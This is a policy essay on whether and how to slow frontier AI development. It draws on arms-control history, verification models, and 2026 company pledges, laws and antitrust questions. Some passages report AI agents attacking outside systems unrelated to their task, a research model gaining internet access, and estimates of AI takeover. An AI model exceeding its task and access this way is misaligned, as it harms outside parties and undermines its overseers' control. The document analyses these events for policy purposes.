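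Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying during each year of delay, and the probability of catastrophe is 20% without a delay. Waiting a year improves that person's chance of living to enjoy the benefits only if it brings the probability of catastrophe below about 19.2%. An older person with a 5% chance of dying would need it to fall below 15.8%. A long delay is therefore hard to justify on this basis unless safety research keeps making progress. On Gan's assumptions it does, and a 12-month delay lowers the probability from 75% to 47%, which would be well worth it for either person. Much of the disagreement is about how much a year of delay would reduce the risk.

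The rest is about whose interests count. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, because a year's wait would matter little to them compared with losing everything in a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that the analysis leaves out other important factors and doesn't settle which timing is best overall. In *Full speed ahead*, a critical reply, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. That reading fits Bostrom's advice on development, but not his advice to pause before deployment.

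Competition also keeps any one company from controlling the technology. Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both imply that fewer companies would be better, but each of those companies would have more power over customers and governments. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect established companies and their profits. These concerns are good reasons to oppose mergers, or rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, but weaker reasons to oppose slowing every company, since a common rule can leave the gaps between them unchanged.

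OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab or company should determine the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should make the rules. This argument counts against a leader imposing a slower pace on others, but it applies equally to a leader whose speed leaves rivals little choice but to keep up.

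## What earlier arms races and dual-use technologies show

Developers who are racing each other would benefit from a common rule, but rivals seldom agree on one. The histories of nuclear weapons, battleships, biological weapons and genetic engineering help explain when they do. In each case, several parties could develop something dangerous, and some of them tried to limit it by agreement.

### Nuclear weapons

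The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in August 1949, almost four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States then developed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design only three years after the American test.

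Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it, and Soviet scientists copied the design closely. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved them a year or two, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium. They also learned from Hiroshima, without spies, that the bomb worked, so Stalin could give it top priority without worrying that the whole effort would fail.

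Fear drove both sides, though the danger was not always real. The United States began its project because it thought Germany might get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building one, but the United States continued its project.

The first attempt at nuclear restraint was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would run all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once these controls worked, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk during the transition, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

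According to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a history from the association of American diplomats, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 first pushed the United States and the Soviet Union toward real arms control. They still disagreed about inspections. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

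Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let international inspectors into their civil nuclear plants. In return they kept access to nuclear power, and the existing nuclear states promised to negotiate disarmament. In the 1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common conditions for sales. A chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) traces the group to the exporters' wish for fair competition between their companies. Preventing the spread of weapons became an aim later.

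President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than half a century later, only nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. Bombs are expensive, and American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own. Forecasts like Kennedy's also included countries that could build a bomb, many of which never decided to. But supplier controls and inspections did make a secret programme slower and riskier.

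The superpowers also had a selfish reason to support these limits. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. They were much slower to limit their own arsenals, and world stockpiles peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. New START, which capped the strategic warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February 2026 (Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*).

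### Battleships

In December 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than any earlier battleship and had ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships had four. Germany put its first comparable ship into service less than three years later.

The new design made Britain's own older fleet, the largest in the world, nearly obsolete. Suppose a leader has 40 battleships and a rival has 20. If a new type makes all 60 almost worthless, the leader's advantage shrinks from 20 ships to however many new ones it can finish before the rival does. Still, not building the new design might not have preserved Britain's advantage for long, because the United States had already authorised two battleships with a similar arrangement of guns, and Japan was building one.

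Germany wanted world-power status and a fleet strong enough to pressure Britain. Britain depended on imported food and thought its survival was at stake. In 1909 an exaggerated scare about secret German shipbuilding led Britain to order eight dreadnoughts in a year instead of four. Talks in 1912 failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Germany also rejected British proposals to pause construction. Britain stayed ahead by outspending Germany.

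After the First World War, the victors faced another expensive race, this time among themselves. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they limited the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. They scrapped many ships and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years.

The treaty had no inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that it didn't need them because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain refused to admit them,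 partly because they would have discovered how few supplies its forces had.

The battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936. Japan, which resented its lower ratio, had given notice two years earlier that it would leave. The other powers knew Japan was leaving, but that gave them no way to keep it in the treaty. Some of the competition had also moved to cruisers and other weapons that the 1922 treaty limited less strictly. Even so, the five powers spent less on battleships for more than a decade.

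### Biological weapons

Japan, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all worked on biological weapons around the Second World War, so there was no single leader for the rest to follow. The United States gave up its programme in 1969. It already had nuclear weapons, and it had little to gain from developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some who later defected said they had believed the United States was cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the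 government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

Inspection would have been difficult because, as Daley points out, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Later negotiations to add inspections failed because of disputes over those secrets, defensive research and export controls.

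The convention did have some effect. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who has written for Perry World House, argues that the norm against biological weapons has at least slowed their spread to smaller states and non-state groups. A rule that can't stop a determined great power may still deter some others from trying.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 scientists in California showed that they could put genes from one organism into bacteria, which would then copy them. Other laboratories could learn the method within months, and they had strong reasons to use it, including curiosity and the credit for publishing first.

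In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists, chaired by Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from animal viruses that might cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. In 1976 the US government turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them a few years later as the feared accidents did not happen.

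The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research required little of scientists, since it covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months. The field was small and nobody yet had a product to sell. Scientists had to publish to get credit, and most American laboratories depended on the same government funder. A similar pause would have been harder to arrange by 1976, when Genentech opened as the first company founded to sell products of the technology.

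Asilomar also left out military research. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while Biopreparat was preparing to use genetic engineering for weapons. The pause worked among people who wanted to belong to an open scientific community, but it could not restrain a secret state programme.

### Conditions that helped

The table sets the main agreements in the four cases against five conditions that seem to have made restraint easier.

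| Condition | Spread of nuclear weapons | Battleships, 1922 | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | no, but few suppliers | yes, five | no | yes |
| Scarce input that others can watch | yes, uranium and plutonium | yes, shipyards and heavy guns | no | partly, research grants |
| Violations visible in time | usually | yes | no | usually, through publication |
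| Shared fear | yes | mainly of the cost | partly | yes |
| Little profit forgone | yes, civil power continued | yes, it saved money | yes | yes, at first |

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that asking states to give up little isn't enough to ensure compliance. Many considered the weapons it banned nearly useless, but one of the most important signatories cheated anyway. Having few parties helps an agreement succeed but isn't essential. Gan mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, on terms the parties could check.

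A country's rank in the race, which the table omits, also affected its willingness to accept limits. A freeze keeps followers behind, so they have less reason than the leader to accept it. The Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and Japan left a treaty that kept its fleet at three fifths the size of the American one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the same problem, and India never joined.

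Four cases are too few to show which conditions are necessary, and it is easy to find conditions that fit the outcomes after the fact. There is better evidence that the ability to detect violations matters, because it also explains the results of a much larger set of negotiations.

### Why openness can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival countries rarely agree to limit weapons, even though building them often leaves both sides no safer and much poorer. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, but that access would also show its rival where to attack.

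In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another watches it. The first state will keep an agreement if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the agreement is worth to both sides together, and it sets the largest reward the cheat could lose. *G* is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. (This version leaves out discounting of the future.)

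Suppose *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. The chance of detection must then be at least as high as in the last column.

| Weapon | λ | *G* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to build, large advantage | 10% | 40 | 22% |
| Quick to build, large advantage | 20% | 40 | 63% |
| Quick to build, smaller advantage | 20% | 20 | 13% |

The last row shows why a treaty that allows each side a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than one that allows none. A few hidden bombs matter much less when each side has a hundred.

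Openness also has an upper limit. If inspections reveal too much, the inspecting state may do better by using the information to attack or to build more weapons of its own. Suppose the inspected state can safely accept only enough openness for a 50% chance of detection. It can then make an agreement about the first and third weapons in the table, but not about the second. Without this limit, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

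Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to prove that he had no weapons would also have helped his enemies find him. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

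Better inspection methods can sometimes verify compliance with a treaty without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. In 1987 the two sides agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

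Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the problem is important, but not that it was always decisive. Domestic politics also mattered. Daley notes that no technical expert had worked out that three inspections were too few and seven were enough. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have so much influence only because neither side can safely offer inspections strict enough to satisfy them.

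### Which technologies are easier to control

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend this argument to 24 military technologies, counting some more than once because they changed over time. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much checking an agreement needs. They also ask how widely a country's forces and economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might learn.

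| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | nuclear and chemical technology |
| Many uses | warships, aircraft, artillery | drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

States have made agreements about technologies in every part of the table. But in the bottom-right corner, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", they find only the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks verification. Nuclear technology is hard to classify as civilian or military because the same plant can make fuel or bomb material. States still accepted inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but not that they would expose other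 military weaknesses.

Long-range missiles show that a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better spy satellites. Both changes probably helped, since satellite photographs are useful for checking limits only if analysts can tell missile sites from space facilities.

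The classification involves judgement, and Vaynman and Volpe place only five cases in the dead zone. Still, satellites moved into the dead zone in the 1970s, and three later rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. This change over time is better evidence than a simple comparison of different technologies, because the countries involved stayed the same.

### How AI compares

The condition that restraint should cost little is hard to meet for AI. Battleship limits saved money, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty left countries free to build nuclear power stations, but the leading AI companies have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue at stake. Coe and Vaynman point out that governments between the world wars could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic loss might have been too great. A complete ban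 on advanced AI would have the same drawback. Slower development would cost less, because companies could keep selling their existing models.

Another important difference is that AI models can be copied. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after Fuchs gave it a bomb design, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Copying also makes disarmament harder to verify. The signatories of the 1922 naval treaty could watch each other scrap battleships, but nobody can be sure that every copy of a model has been deleted. Daley therefore argues that monitors have to detect a forbidden training run before it ends, because finding out after the model has spread is too late.

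Private companies develop most frontier AI, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes and ordered the battleships. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI companies can now change global security faster than states can write rules. Private ownership could make inspections easier, because inspections should pose fewer security risks at non-military sites run by civilian companies, according to Coe and Vaynman. But a large data centre may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. Inspectors there could learn both how a company trains its models and how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

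AI most resembles nuclear materials in its need for chips, because few companies can make them and a large training run needs thousands. Brundage adds that a chip can do only a limited number of calculations a second. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and can account for most of their use, they can estimate how much computing remains hidden.

Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same volume, call an international AI inspectorate on the nuclear model fundamentally flawed. They expect that inspectors would need access to algorithms and training data, and they put AI in the dead zone. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, similarly objects to treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap, because it is a general-purpose capability. Both arguments are strong against limits on what people use AI for, but weaker against limits on very large training runs, which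 are closer to missile silos than to fermenters because outsiders can find the sites and estimate their size. Vaynman and Volpe also say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need specialised factories, but the AI industry depends on TSMC and ASML.

Rapid change weakens even this advantage. A battleship limit stayed meaningful for years because nobody could suddenly build the same ship with a third of the steel. But the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, so a fixed compute limit soon allows the capabilities it was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities by computing for longer before they answer, without a new training run. Daley warns that AI could also extract secrets from records that seemed harmless when a country handed them over for monitoring, which gives countries a reason to share less.

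The number of parties is more promising. Gan notes that an agreement between the two leading AI powers would involve few players with a very large shared stake. But the two may not share the fear equally. NIPP argues that China, which is behind, gains most if others slow down while it tries to speed up. Brundage, however, thinks neither government wants the other to lose control of its AI. That interest is real, but the United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and an AI accident serious enough to prompt similar cooperation could be one people can't recover from.

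### Does calling it an arms race help to create one?

Some researchers object to comparing AI development to the nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in AI of the secrecy and technology controls that marked that race, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that American actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying behind this story. If Chinese leaders come to believe it, they may start racing.

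History gives this objection some support. The United States built the atomic bomb for fear of a German project that was never close to producing one, and Britain doubled its orders for battleships because of an exaggerated scare about German shipbuilding. During the 1960 election campaign, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Soviet Union then had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build a thousand of one type alone.

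Those who favour competing hard reply that waiting for proof of a race could be fatal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024, as summarised by Rendall and colleagues, that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. This argument depends on the lead being large and the leader being willing to use it that way. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent, because in 1946 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and still couldn't get the Soviet Union to accept its terms.

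The language of an arms race is only one source of the pressure to compete. Anthropic and OpenAI would still compete for customers if nobody mentioned China, and DeepSeek had reasons to match o1 whatever politicians called it. Changing the language wouldn't remove those incentives, but it could ease the part of the rivalry that depends on fear. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford who also wrote for the Perry World House volume, doubts that even human-level AI would let a country seize much territory from a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, coming second would be less dangerous than the language of an arms race suggests, and governments would have less reason to treat every month of delay as a threat.

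## Slowing down by company agreement or domestic law

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

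IFP, a Washington think tank, calls the term "pacing" vague and proposes pacing only under certain conditions. The government would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and compute into safety research or spreading existing AI more widely.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task, including those of the company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

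He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI goes wrong. Today's models can, so he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
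2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay the same day. Their agreement did not commit any of them to a particular speed.

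On 30 November Amodei proposed putting limits into law. The five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

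### The "race to the top"

Amodei justifies building frontier AI with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a company that develops AI carefully and succeeds commercially can lead its rivals to adopt its practices. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

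He acknowledges a tension in this strategy, which is that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the field. Nobody has measured either effect, but the two could cancel out. Suppose the probability of catastrophe would be 20% without the company. If its example cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, the probability falls to 15%. If the faster pace also leaves less time for safety research and raises that risk by a third, the probability returns to 20%.

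Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example leads others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate and notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place.

The race to the top probably works better for some practices than for others. It can improve how companies test their models, because rivals gain by copying outside audits if those audits attract researchers and customers. But it gives little reason to expect rivals to follow a leader that slows down, since they gain by keeping their pace.

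### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers of frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
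2. an internal team that checks that these controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI or penalize those that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A working board committee might have caught the problem, but only if someone had passed the warnings on.

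Gan applies the racing model described earlier to the accord. If the audits led every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety research instead of 5%, racing companies would spend all the rest on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, it would fall to 4%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would race faster and lose 26 to 34% of the benefit.

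The model doesn't cover how well auditors work, but the accord itself gives no company a reason to go more slowly.

### Companies that paused or promised to

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls the company introduced, including a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

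These pauses show that a leader can stop for a short time without falling far behind. Even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for the 11 days in September, it would have fallen less than one point behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index at this year's pace. By mid-November, OpenAI was level with Anthropic. But both pauses were short, and at least the second was a response to a specific failure, so they are poor evidence that a company would accept a long delay to let safety research catch up.

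Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. On 18 November critics cited this decision in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They also accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the signatories included both safety researchers and people who want faster AI progress.

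The February decision fits the theory of why leaders rarely slow down alone, but that doesn't fully answer the critics. The race to the top depends on rivals copying Anthropic, and they could also copy its decision to drop a promise that had become burdensome.

Anthropic's newer promises are smaller. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff to far more capable AI would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks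 would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effects are small because research continues with the previous model during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it leaves him almost speechless. He supposes that AI might need only six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and the continuing research would make the real delay shorter.

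Investors did not punish Anthropic for this restraint. Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Shareholders may have liked the idea of a law that would bind Anthropic's rivals, or they may have noticed that the company was giving up little.

### When competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement between companies could achieve more than separate promises, but it may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

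| Agreement between AI companies | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share information about attacks or dangerous model behaviour | low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Use common safety tests and standards | usually low, unless the standards shut out rivals |
| Delay new models, or cap research, by the same amount | high, because customers get better products later |
| Fix prices or divide up customers | illegal outright |

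An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if the motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it feared that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and AI companies would have to make a similar argument.

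Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, which they say gives paying customers less for their money, but not to a company slowing down by itself. The case looks weak on the public evidence. Three executives praised a rival's essay, but none committed to a particular pace, and their companies kept releasing stronger models. Still, the suit shows how quickly talks about an actual limit could end up in court, where successful plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

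A government could reduce this risk in several ways:

- The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but this doesn't stop private lawsuits.
- A federal law on joint research guarantees registered projects the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. It doesn't generally cover promises to hold back one's other research.
- The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.
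- Congress could pass a specific exemption.

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. AI companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are consistent, though, because either a law or an agreement could satisfy a company that would slow down only if its rivals did.

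A better objection to a broad exemption is that the companies would set the terms themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks contributors whether coordinated slowing is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

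Companies could probably agree on testing standards without an antitrust exemption, but they would probably need one to agree on a common speed limit. Gan suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law that directly limits every company avoids the problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything. Antitrust law also generally allows them to lobby together for such a law.

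### The law in December 2026

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than seven minutes of revenue at Anthropic's October sales rate.

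The European Union's AI Act is stricter, though it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models sold in the EU must test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic at the October rate, and can order the company to withdraw a model.

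No American federal law requires safety tests before a frontier model's release, and the main binding federal rules on frontier AI concern exports. In June Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release (CGTN (2026)). Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, evaluate early versions of their models (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the June order to make testing mandatory.

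A federal law could also weaken state laws. Amodei wants any federal bill to mainly set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state law on matters such as deepfakes but not on frontier safety.

### What stricter laws would do to the incentive to race

Disclosure requirements hardly change the incentive to race, because a company that must publish its safety plans still gains as much by being first. Disclosure may help careful companies attract staff and customers, and it shows regulators what to look for. Amodei wrote in a June essay that safety advocates had focused on transparency laws because little else seemed possible at the time, but he called such measures insufficient.

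Mandatory tests before release protect testing time that a racing company might otherwise cut, but they don't remove the advantage of finishing early. If two companies finish their models 14 days apart and both must wait 30 days, they still release them 14 days apart. While they wait, each can use its new model for research unless the law also covers use inside the company, so Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

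Liability reduces the hazard externality by making a company pay for harm to others. If each of the three racing companies in Gan's model counted all the danger that its own research adds for the industry, they would spend 3.1% of their compute on research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 33% instead of 75%. Real liability would achieve much less, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $1 trillion has no financial reason to care about the other $9 trillion of damage from a $10 trillion disaster. After the worst disasters, there might be no court left to collect damages. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want liability alongside regulation, and neither thinks liability is enough alone.

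Embedded evaluators make a common limit more credible by exposing companies that secretly race ahead, although they don't slow a company down themselves. Bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee are a precedent. The main difficulty is that evaluators would see valuable research secrets, so companies will resist giving them full access unless every rival has to do the same.

Only direct limits on research prevent a company from spending more to move faster. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety portion. A company that used that portion for capability research would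 pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its rivals.

Amodei's proposed waiting period instead limits which models a company may use for research. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of nine months. A longer wait has the most effect if AI is improving itself very quickly, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object.

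### Would slowing American companies help if China kept racing?

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods and models to steal. If China was about to take the lead anyway, American companies could speed up again. In the group's worked example, a good domestic regime cuts the probability of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead. Racing might even help China more, since American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state.

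Gan models the effect of domestic rules when the follower keeps racing. In this model, some rules make the world less safe, even though Gan assumes that the follower gets most of its progress from the leader and slows down when the leader does.

| Rule for the leader | Probability of catastrophe | Part originating with the follower | Probability if both sides' takeoffs run to completion |
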